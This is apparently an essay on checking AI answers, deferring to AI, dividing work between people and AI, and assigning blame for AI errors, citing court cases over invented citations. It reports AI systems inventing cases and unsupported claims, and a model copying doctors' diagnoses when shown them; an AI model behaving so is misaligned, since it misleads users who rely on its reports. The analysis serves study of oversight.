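Looking up a paper's title can't show whether the paper supports a claim about it. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that attaching a paper to a claim establishes nothing until somebody has read the paper. People misreported sources long before AI. Topaz and colleagues cite a 2015 review of how accurately medical articles report their sources, and note that errors were common.

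The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that measured the two problems separately. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, made each kind of error on research questions.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reference itself | 38.6% | 7% |
| Content that the source did not support | 83.9% | 29.5% |

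Web search removed most of the faulty references but left many unsupported claims. Someone who confirmed only that each source existed would have missed most of the remaining errors. Across all subjects tested, which also included law, medicine and programming, Claude with web search hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38 per cent. Newer models may do better.

Suppose Ruth is writing an article for her local newspaper. An AI system tells her that people accept 80 per cent of the wrong answers they get from AI, and cites Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. She checks the claim in four steps:

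1. She finds the paper without using the AI's link. She searches for the title, opens the paper itself and compares the authors and year.
2. She reads the passage that contains the figure, including the paragraphs around it. The 80 per cent covers only people who chose to open the chatbot. If the passage had taken the figure from another paper, she would have needed to open that one too.
3. She checks the sample and scope. The figure comes from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a deliberately faulty chatbot, not from everyday questions.
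4. She looks for corrections, retractions and newer versions on the publisher's page and in the database that Retraction Watch keeps.

The paper exists and the figure is in it, but the AI's claim is too broad. Ruth could write instead that people who consulted a faulty chatbot about tricky puzzles followed 80 per cent of its wrong answers.

### Checking data analysis and code

AI systems also analyse data and write the code for the analysis. Suppose a teacher asks one whether a course raised her students' test scores, and it reports an average rise of 8 points. She should first rerun the code on the original file to confirm that it produces this number. Running the code also exposes invented software packages, which Queen and Zou found are now less of a problem but still occur.

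Rerunning the code won't reveal a mistake in it, because the mistake will produce the same result each time. The teacher also needs to test the code on a case where she knows the answer. She could add 5 points to every final score in a copy of the file and see whether the reported rise becomes 13.

Then she should check which students the code excluded. If 100 students started the course and only 60 took the final test, the code may have dropped the other 40 and correctly calculated an average rise of 8 points for the 60 who stayed. If the other 40 learned nothing, the average rise for all 100 was (60 × 8 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 4.8 points.

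### What a proof checker can establish

In mathematics, software can do much more of the checking. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds.

However, the formal statement may not express what its author meant. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. The proof is correct, but an author who meant ordinary subtraction has proved a different statement.

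The same problem can arise with famous theorems. In September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth (roughly, free of sudden changes), according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a largely autonomous search in which people set the objectives, directed resources and combined intermediate findings.

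In simplified form, the theorem is that there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. A mathematician who checks the formal version has to read each of its conditions. If the formal version didn't require a smooth force, the proof might concern a much easier problem. The definition of a solution matters just as much. If a mistake in the definition meant that nothing could count as a solution, the theorem would be trivially true, and the proof checker would accept a very short proof. One way to catch this is to test the definition on a case with a known answer, as with the teacher's altered test scores, by confirming that a fluid at rest with no force acting on it counts as a solution.

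Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the original problem well. Celik and Al-Hashimi add that people must also work out what the result contributes to mathematics, which a proof checker can't determine.

### Must one understand a result to answer for it?

The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, require each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but one of them must be able to explain the result.

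A video is weak evidence that an author understands the work, since the author could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions would be a better test, but they would take much more of the reviewers' time. Even a good explanation doesn't show that a proof is correct.

Some people would say that nobody needs to understand a proof if a proof checker has accepted it. Mathematicians already accept results that are impractical to check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. If the formal statement is right and the checker works, the theorem is true even if its author is confused about the proof. Refusing to publish it until somebody understood the proof would keep others from using a true result.

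In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. These scientists may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that AI tools can test. Or they may believe the tools have no point of view, when the tools reflect their training data and the people who built them. Scientists could then produce more research while understanding less.

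The argument that researchers should understand their own work is strongest for empirical science. No software can confirm that a survey asked the right people or that an experiment measured what it was meant to measure, so researchers who misunderstand their work may publish a false conclusion. In mathematics, a proof checker catches false steps, but it doesn't stop people from studying only the problems that AI systems are good at. A mathematician who doesn't understand a proof also can't easily adapt its method to another problem or see why the method fails there.

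Stoyanov and Ilieva propose a standard between these two views. Researchers who present a claim must understand the essential chain of evidence and reasoning behind it, and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider it when challenged. They don't have to be able to reproduce every technical step. A researcher who had no real control over the work does not meet the standard just by putting their name on the paper. By this standard, the graduate student who could not defend her own review article should not have submitted it.

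The essential chain is less clear for a long, machine-checked proof. It could be the proof's main ideas, or just the facts that the formal statement is faithful, the axioms are standard and the checker accepted every step. Which of these it is should depend on what the author asserts. An author who says only that the theorem is true can answer for that claim by understanding the statement and how the software checked the proof. If the author also says that the proof explains why a fluid's speed can become infinite, they need to understand the proof itself.

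## How should people and AI divide the work of finding things out?

Mathematicians who accept a machine-checked proof rely on software for work they couldn't do by hand. People have relied on one another in the same way for much longer, and decades before language models existed, philosophers were debating when this is reasonable.

### Relying on other people

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but not all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, and concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". On his account, if Ruth has good reason to think that a cardiologist has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to accept it, even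 if she couldn't follow the cardiologist's explanation. If she insisted on judging every question like this herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, so no author could have repeated the work alone.

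Hardwig says a lay person's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that people depend on experts. Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When Ruth believed she needed three months' validity on her passport, her chain ended with a language model, and perhaps nobody had any evidence for the figure. If she had opened the ministry's page, the chain would have ended with a source that had the evidence.

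Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community should divide its effort. He imagines chemists who want to find a molecule's structure, either from X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them. If model-building was the only method that would have worked, the whole community fails.

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people who use it, n, but each extra person adds less:

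chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly adding people raises that chance. Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.5, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and at most one method can work. The community has a 50 per cent chance of success if all ten use X-rays, and a 73 per cent chance if six use X-rays and four build models.

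Kitcher argues that ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves between methods. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A chemist can then improve her chances of winning by leaving a crowded method for a neglected one. In an example with ten chemists, nobody gains by switching once seven use X-rays and three build models, and the community then has a 72 per cent chance of success. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* compares Kitcher's model with later ones and traces many of the benefits of dividing the work to differences among the researchers.

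If everyone consults the same leading AI model, each person may be choosing the best source, but together they are like the ten chemists who all use X-rays. Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because the models share many errors. A model also lacks the ambition that might lead a person to try a neglected method. Someone who runs a hundred AI agents can assign some of them to such a method, but has to think of doing so.

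### What keeps this trust in order

People can depend on experts they cannot check because training, reputation and sanctions make experts more reliable. A surgeon must pass examinations before she can operate, she loses referrals if her results are bad, and she can lose her licence. Hardwig adds that lay people can ask other experts about her, and can refuse to defer to her if she is lying or has an interest in the outcome.

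AI systems have reputations, and testers can ask a model thousands of questions, far more than any surgeon answers in an examination. But a model's reputation and test results apply to a particular version, which the developer may replace within months. Examinations are also less informative about AI than about people. A doctor who passes usually has abilities the examination didn't test, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened, but a model that passes may lack them.

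A model has nothing to lose, so sanctions work only through its developer, who can lose customers or lawsuits and therefore has a reason to reduce errors. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) suggests that instruments get their authority from the people who make them. This fits a thermometer better than a language model, whose developers may know nothing about some of the subjects it describes, such as passport rules.

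Liu, Li and colleagues propose a kind of reputation for individual pieces of AI reasoning. If an AI assistant recommended a software design, it would set out its claims, its evidence and the limits of the advice in a record that an engineer could inspect and approve. Later users would see which parts somebody had checked, and who had done it.

### Should people defer to a better source?

If an AI system is right more often than Ruth, she could believe whatever it tells her or weigh its answer against her own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when people recognise an authority on a question, its belief should replace their own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this view but explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She still knows she is in a hurry,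 but doesn't weigh this against the law.

The main argument for replacement comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose someone makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She is wrong as often as the authority when she ends up agreeing with it, and more often when she still overrules it, so she would do best to follow it every time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green only 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

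Lackey objects that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's have no defence when the authority says something outrageous. If a churchgoer accepts her pastor as a moral authority and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, she would have to set aside all her evidence to the contrary. Lackey thinks of experts as advisers, and in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) she argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's to them.

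In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects to the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it too. If his belief replaced her reasons, she would now believe the theorem because he does, even though she understands why it is true.

Defenders of replacement can answer the pastor example. Jäger describes a doctor who has always given sensible advice but then tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, who defends replacement, thinks lay people can always make such judgements from general evidence, for instance that other authorities disagree or that the expert has contradicted herself.

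Raz's argument also assumes that the person has no other relevant information, but Ruth often has some. If the ministry's page contradicts the AI, she should believe the page, however good the AI's record is. Raz's argument is much stronger when she has only a feeling that the AI is wrong.

### Overruling a system that is 95 per cent accurate

Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and then sees the answers of an AI system that is right 95 per cent of the time. She is right 80 per cent of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

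| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 760 | 40 |
| Ruth wrong | 190 | 10 |

If she always accepts the AI's answer, she gets 950 right. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of the 230 disagreements, she gets 760 + 95 + 20 = 875 right, because she corrects 20 of the AI's errors but rejects 95 of its right answers.

If she weighed the two answers correctly, she would also accept the AI's every time, because it is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements. But she would know which answers to doubt. When she and the AI agree, they are wrong 1.3 per cent of the time (10 in 770). When they disagree, the AI is wrong 17 per cent of the time (40 in 230). If she had ignored her own answer, she would have put the risk of error at 5 per cent in both cases.

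Ruth can therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to check. Suppose she looks up all 230 disputed answers and overrules the AI on 40, correcting 35 errors and introducing five. She finishes with 980 right answers. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the AI raises accuracy only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

### Does a human check improve the result?

Many rules for using AI assume that human review improves the result. But the evidence on whether people improve AI's work is much less encouraging than the evidence on whether AI helps people.

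Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people, AI and the two together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the stronger of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the stronger one when people were better at the task, and to fall short of it when AI was better. Results were also worse for decisions than for creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so many tested systems much weaker than today's, and AI is now better than people at more tasks.

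In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to design a better way for doctors and AI to work together on diagnosis. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments. Seventy doctors worked on up to six written cases each.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
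| Doctors with reference materials and search engines | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their own answer, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors clearly did better with the AI than without it, but they didn't do better than the AI alone. The small gap between the AI alone and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant. When doctors answered before seeing the AI's analysis, seeing it raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases and lowered it in 8 per cent. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes reviews from 2026 that also found doctors did better on average with language models, although the size of the gain varied and many of the studies had a risk of bias.

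The AI also tended to copy the doctor's diagnoses, as models have in other tests. In 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it was given them before making its list, compared with 3 per cent when it wasn't.

More recent systems have a larger lead over doctors working alone. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its MAI-DxO system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The study didn't test doctors working with the AI,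 so it can't show whether their review would have helped. But a generalist who overruled this system on a hunch would usually make the diagnosis worse.

In physics, checking a model's answers has exposed errors in experts' own solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer turned out to be right in every case.

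Chandra and colleagues re-examined both the solution and the answer key wherever the two differed. If they had trusted the key, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. People who have the time and knowledge can review AI work in the same way.

### Why keep people in the work?

AI's failures in unusual cases are a common reason for having people check its work, but a good one only if people do better in those cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases were unusual, and the doctors did much worse than the AI. People are more useful when a case depends on something the system doesn't know or has misread. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI stated that a patient had a fever, and a doctor noticed that the temperature was 99.6°F, below the US threshold of 100.4°F. The cases also came with the patient's history and test results already written down. In a clinic, somebody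 has to examine the patient, and may notice something that never reaches the record.

Human diagnoses can also improve an AI's answers. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports that, in a study of 35 cases, models did particularly well when given the pooled diagnoses of several junior doctors. A group's list probably includes possibilities the model would have missed.

People also choose the questions. Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents asked for new physics problems concentrate on details that physicists find uninteresting, and that they are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one still worth solving. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions, but *FrontierPhysics* (2026) found something similar in 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at complete research projects. The agent often missed the key literature, gave a weak motivation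 for its project or lacked physical intuition. Physics mistakes such as wrong calculations caused fewer than half of its failures.

Some questions depend on what somebody values. An AI system may be better than any doctor at estimating that an operation would give a patient two more years of life but carry a one in ten chance of losing her speech. Whether she should take that chance depends on how she wants to live. Institutions also want an identifiable person to answer for a decision, but someone who only approves the AI's output may have too little control over the decision to deserve the blame for it.

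Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for people who serve as experts, even if others should often defer. This suggests dividing the work between people who use AI answers and experts who check them. A patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis she can't assess. But if every cardiologist just adopts the model's diagnosis, their agreement gives her no further evidence that it is right.

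### The ironies of automation

Cardiologists can catch a model's errors only while they still know how to diagnose. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operators then have to watch a system that rarely fails, and people are bad at doing this for long periods. When the system does fail, they must take over after months without practice, in unusual conditions that need more skill than normal work.

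Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies directly to AI. If a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may be unable to tell whether the machine's decisions are right. She also noticed that automation can seem to work well at first because the operators learned their skills by doing the job manually, which the next generation won't have done. Her suggestions included regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators.

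The best-known medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. When experienced doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

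The fall fits Bainbridge's account, but the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have become busier. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because AI helped doctors examine some of the later patients.

Kuhn and colleagues describe randomised trials from 2026 in which people did better with AI help, but then did worse without it and gave up more often. Among those with access to AI, 61 per cent used it mainly to get direct solutions, and their unaided performance fell below its starting level. The 27 per cent who used it for hints and clarification improved. Because the two groups had started at the same level, Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used AI. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been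 keener to learn.

AI may also remove the work that turns beginners into experts. Chandra and colleagues say that, until recently, some of their problems would have made good first projects for young physicists, who could learn the methods and publish an original result. A supervisor can still set such a problem as an exercise, but the student knows that an AI agent could solve it for a few dollars.

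Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people can now navigate by the stars, and most people will never need to. A skill is worth keeping if somebody must take over when the system fails, if checking the system requires it, or if people enjoy having it. A hospital that expects its doctors to keep working during a computer failure should therefore have them do some diagnoses without AI. It could compare those diagnoses with the AI's afterwards, so that patients still benefit from the better answer.

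### Who should do what?

The best division of work depends on the task. The table gives a reasonable allocation based on evidence from late 2026 and states when each assignment should change.

| Task | Who should do it | When this should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | A person, with suggestions from AI | Experts who don't know who proposed which question rate the AI's questions as highly as their colleagues' |
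| Searching for sources and drafting an answer | AI | Finding and fixing its errors takes longer than doing the work by hand |
| Well-defined calculations | AI, with a second method when the stakes are high | Its error rate on that kind of problem is higher than an expert's |
| Examining a patient or inspecting a site | A person | Sensors and automated interviews miss no more than a person does |
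| Diagnosing from a complete record | AI and a doctor separately, who then re-examine any disagreement | The doctor's changes introduce more errors than they correct |
| Confirming that a source supports an important claim | A person who opens the source | Software misses fewer unsupported claims, and its errors are independent of the answer's |
| Choosing between outcomes that people value differently | The person who will live with the result | She decides to delegate the choice and can take it back |
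| Keeping up a skill needed in an emergency | A person, through regular practice without AI | A reliable backup makes it unnecessary for people to take over |

Diagnosis may be the first of these assignments to change. A hospital could find out whether it should by recording the doctor's and the AI's initial diagnoses, the final decision and what the illness turned out to be. Suppose doctors overrule the AI in 60 of 1,000 cases. If they correct 40 errors and introduce 20, their review is worth keeping. If they correct 20 and introduce 40, the hospital should let the AI's diagnosis stand unless a doctor can point to something specific it missed, such as a finding from the examination.

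## Who is responsible when a false answer gets through?

Suppose the hospital lets the AI's diagnosis stand and the patient turns out to have a different illness. The doctor followed the hospital's policy, the hospital had good evidence for the policy, and the developer never promised that its system would always be right. It isn't obvious who is to blame, or whether anyone is. Many people think that whoever uses an AI's output is solely responsible for it.

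### The argument for blaming only the user

Ruth gave her brother the wrong passport rule and he missed his flight. Applied to her, the argument runs:

1. A notice on the screen told her that the system could make mistakes.
2. She could have checked the answer.
3. She chose to rely on it and to repeat it.
4. People who knowingly take a risk they could have avoided are responsible for the result.
5. So Ruth is responsible, and nobody else is.

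There are good reasons for this view. Only Ruth knew what she was going to do with the figure. The developer couldn't have known that she would pass it on to somebody with four months left on his passport. She could also have stopped the error more easily than anyone else, by opening a link. And people who expect to be held responsible for errors have a reason to look for them.

But the conclusion doesn't follow. If a garage fits faulty brakes and the driver speeds, both are at fault for the crash. The argument shows at most that Ruth is responsible. To show that nobody else is, it would have to show that everyone else behaved properly, but it includes no premise about them.

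Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, but in a trial the standard ChatGPT warning made almost no difference to medical students' diagnoses. Because the same notice appears under every answer, it doesn't tell readers which answers are wrong. It does mean that users can no longer say they had no idea chatbots make mistakes. But a developer who knows that people ignore the notice can't count it as a working safeguard.

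Ruth could have checked her answer, but many people can't check theirs. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal she can't see. An AI system gives her a percentage chance that it is a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but she doesn't know that it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. Babushkina thinks she still has to ask what the output gives her reason to believe, because relying on AI is not like having a gun to one's head. She could refuse to take the animal home until somebody has looked at it. Someone who can't check an answer can often choose a safe action instead. A sick person who can't reach a doctor may have no safe action to choose, and then it seems unfair to blame her for following the best advice she could get.

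Employees may also have little choice about how much they rely on AI. Suppose an insurance company requires a clerk to approve 60 AI-drafted letters a day, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. She can check only 40 in an eight-hour shift. If 5 per cent of the drafts contain an error, she will approve about one wrong letter a day without checking it, because the workload the company set leaves no time to check the other 20.

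Pressure is a weaker excuse for someone who could have relieved it. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, a lawyer had filed unchecked material from ChatGPT while two of his close relatives were dying. The judge was sympathetic, but pointed out that the lawyer could have asked his colleagues for help or the court for more time.

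### What a person takes on by asserting something

A better reason to hold users responsible, which applies with or without warnings, is that people who assert a claim invite others to rely on it. They owe those others reasonable care, whether the claim came from a book, a friend or an AI system. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), a case about invented citations, the judge in the Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, wrote that lawyers' obligations "precede by centuries the age of electronic research and artificial intelligence".

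This duty also applies to people who can't check. Ruth needed no expertise to say that her figure came from an AI system and that she hadn't looked it up. Being unable to check an answer may excuse someone for believing it, but not for stating it without qualification to somebody who will act on it.

However, the duty covers only what a person asserts, so it doesn't clear anyone else of responsibility. When the clerk approves a letter, the insurance company is telling the customer that the policy doesn't cover a flood, so it owes the customer reasonable care too.

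### Epistemic blame and its excuses

Suppose Ruth had told nobody about the three-month figure and had come to no harm. Her brother, hearing the story later, might still have thought she should have known better than to trust the figure. Philosophers call this response epistemic blame, which is blame for forming or keeping a belief badly, whether or not the belief hurts anyone.

Philosophers disagree about what epistemic blame consists of. Jessica Brown, in *What is Epistemic Blame?* (2020), suggests that it combines a belief that somebody believed badly with a desire that they had not, and that together these lead to reactions such as criticism. Cameron Boult, in the book *Epistemic Blame* (2024), sees it as a change in a relationship. People normally expect one another to be reasonably careful about the truth, and when Ruth falls short, her brother stops taking her word about entry rules.

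One objection to Boult is that people also stop relying on a faulty thermometer, but they don't blame it. He can reply that nobody had that kind of relationship with the thermometer. If so, losing trust in a chatbot is not the same as blaming it, and blame must go to the people who made, supplied or used it.

An excuse shows that nobody could reasonably have expected the person to do better, perhaps because she was misled, couldn't check or had to act at once. It doesn't make her belief well founded. Ignorance can also be an excuse, but a weaker one as the risk becomes better known. The judge in *Lexos* said that by the summer of 2025 a reasonably competent lawyer should have known that AI systems invent cases. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse once somebody has found an error. One of the *Lexos* lawyers had corrected a faulty citation in an earlier draft for the same case, but still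 didn't check the next ones.

Admitting a mistake afterwards can reduce the penalty, but it doesn't excuse the mistake. In August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, because of the circumstances he described and because he understood how serious the mistake was. The judge contrasted him with another lawyer who had known that nobody could find a case and kept silent.

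### When nobody seems to be in control

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. An engineer who programs a machine's every step can do that. But when a machine learns its behaviour from data, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them, and the machine can't be blamed either. Ruth's case seems to fit, because no engineer at the AI company wrote or approved the words "three months".

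Developers can measure roughly how many of a system's answers will be wrong, even though they can't predict which ones. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst is responsible for deciding to sell the beer, even if it can't identify the bottle. Similarly, a developer is responsible for releasing a system with a known error rate, for how it describes that system, and for using training methods that reward guessing.

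Victims can be compensated when nobody is to blame. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable care. This is useful because a careful check still misses a few false claims, and someone who relied on one may not have been at fault either.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that one person takes blame that belongs to a whole system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised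 for. Many accounts blamed the pilots and paid less attention to the automation that had left them unprepared.

The clerk with 60 letters a day is in a moral crumple zone, but not everyone who makes a mistake with AI is in one. Most of the lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up, and nobody made them file the document unread. To tell the difference, one can ask whether the person had the knowledge, time and authority to stop the error. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in January 2026, a senior lawyer fired a new lawyer who had used AI to prepare a memorandum. The new lawyer may have had less knowledge, time and authority than her boss, who hadn't read the cases in the memorandum either. The judge criticised the senior lawyer for not explaining why she hadn't read them, or why she hadn't treated the mistake as a lesson.

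Rules that require human oversight can create crumple zones. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems by giving the impression that somebody is in charge. He would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, recommends this approach for European AI policy.

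Green is right that a policy can't assume that oversight works, since people often follow wrong advice even when they have a reason to be careful. But some forms of oversight do work, as they did for experienced quiz teams who answered before they saw the AI's suggestions. Institutional review takes place before a system goes into use, so it can't catch individual wrong answers. Institutions need both this review and human checks, and requiring evidence, as Green does, is a good way to decide which human checks to keep.

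### How courts have divided the blame among lawyers

Several lawyers often work on the same document, so American courts have had to decide which of them is responsible for a false citation. In *Jordan*, two children had won a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority after suffering brain damage from lead paint. The authority's lawyers challenged the verdict with a brief citing *Mack v. Anderson*, a case ChatGPT had invented. The partner who drafted that part had not read the case, and told the court she expected her work to go through several layers of review. Lead counsel, who signed the brief, relied on the drafters. He said he had looked for typos and factual mistakes, and that nobody expected him to check the brief's more than 58 citations.

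The judge did not fine the drafter because the Illinois rule applies only to the person who signs, though he said her conduct was "not blameless". (Another judge had fined her $10 over invented cases in a different lawsuit.) He ordered lead counsel to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. Together these sums covered the 59.5 hours the children's lawyer had spent exposing the errors, at $1,000 an hour.

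The judge accepted that lead counsel might not have been able to read every case, but said he should at least have read a newly found one that favoured his side on the trial's central dispute. The judge was more troubled that, after the other side exposed *Mack*, lead counsel had told the court three times that it was the only error. Lead counsel had had 58 days to read the other cases and apparently hadn't. The children's lawyer found 14 places where the brief cited a case for something that wasn't in it.

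In *Lexos*, all five lawyers who signed broke the federal rule that requires a reasonable inquiry, because none of them could delegate that duty. Judge Julie Robinson then set the penalties according to how much each lawyer was at fault.

| Lawyer | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Used ChatGPT, didn't check the results and didn't tell the others | $5,000, and loss of permission to appear in that court |
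| Two partners | Signed briefs they had not read, and did not accept responsibility | $3,000 each |
| Local counsel | Read the briefs but didn't check the citations, and admitted his fault | $1,000 |
| Junior associate | Did a technical edit, with instructions not to review the substance | Public admonishment only |

The partners argued that their firm's ban on using AI for court documents should protect them. The judge disagreed, because a ban without training, enforcement or checks did little to stop false citations, and it didn't apply to co-counsel from another firm. The partners could have avoided the problem by not signing.

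Responsibility is hard to assign when lawyers from another state handle a lawsuit, because a lawyer from the court's own area, known as local counsel, usually has to sign with them, often at short notice. According to Keckley (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. An Oregon judge was stricter in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where local counsel had to pay 15 per cent of the other side's costs and fees, or $14,205.66, although he said his out-of-state colleague was mainly responsible for the strategy and the main motions (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

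Some courts also expect opposing lawyers to catch false citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a federal appeals court admonished a lawyer for citing two nonexistent cases and a false quotation. She denied using AI, which the court found "plausible" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*). Mondaq reports that she had copied the cases from another brief, but she was still responsible for checking them. The court said the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not sanction them or create a formal duty to audit an opponent's work.

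Opposing lawyers have to read a brief anyway and usually have access to a legal database, so they are well placed to find an invented case. But they didn't cause the error, and their client may have to pay for the time it takes to find it. Even so, according to the ABA Journal, a court considering sanctions over fabricated citations in 2025 held it against the opposing side that they seemed to have learned of the problem only from the court's order. A Minnesota court said judges should not be "the last line of defense" against invented cases.

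### Companies that offer chatbots, and companies that build them

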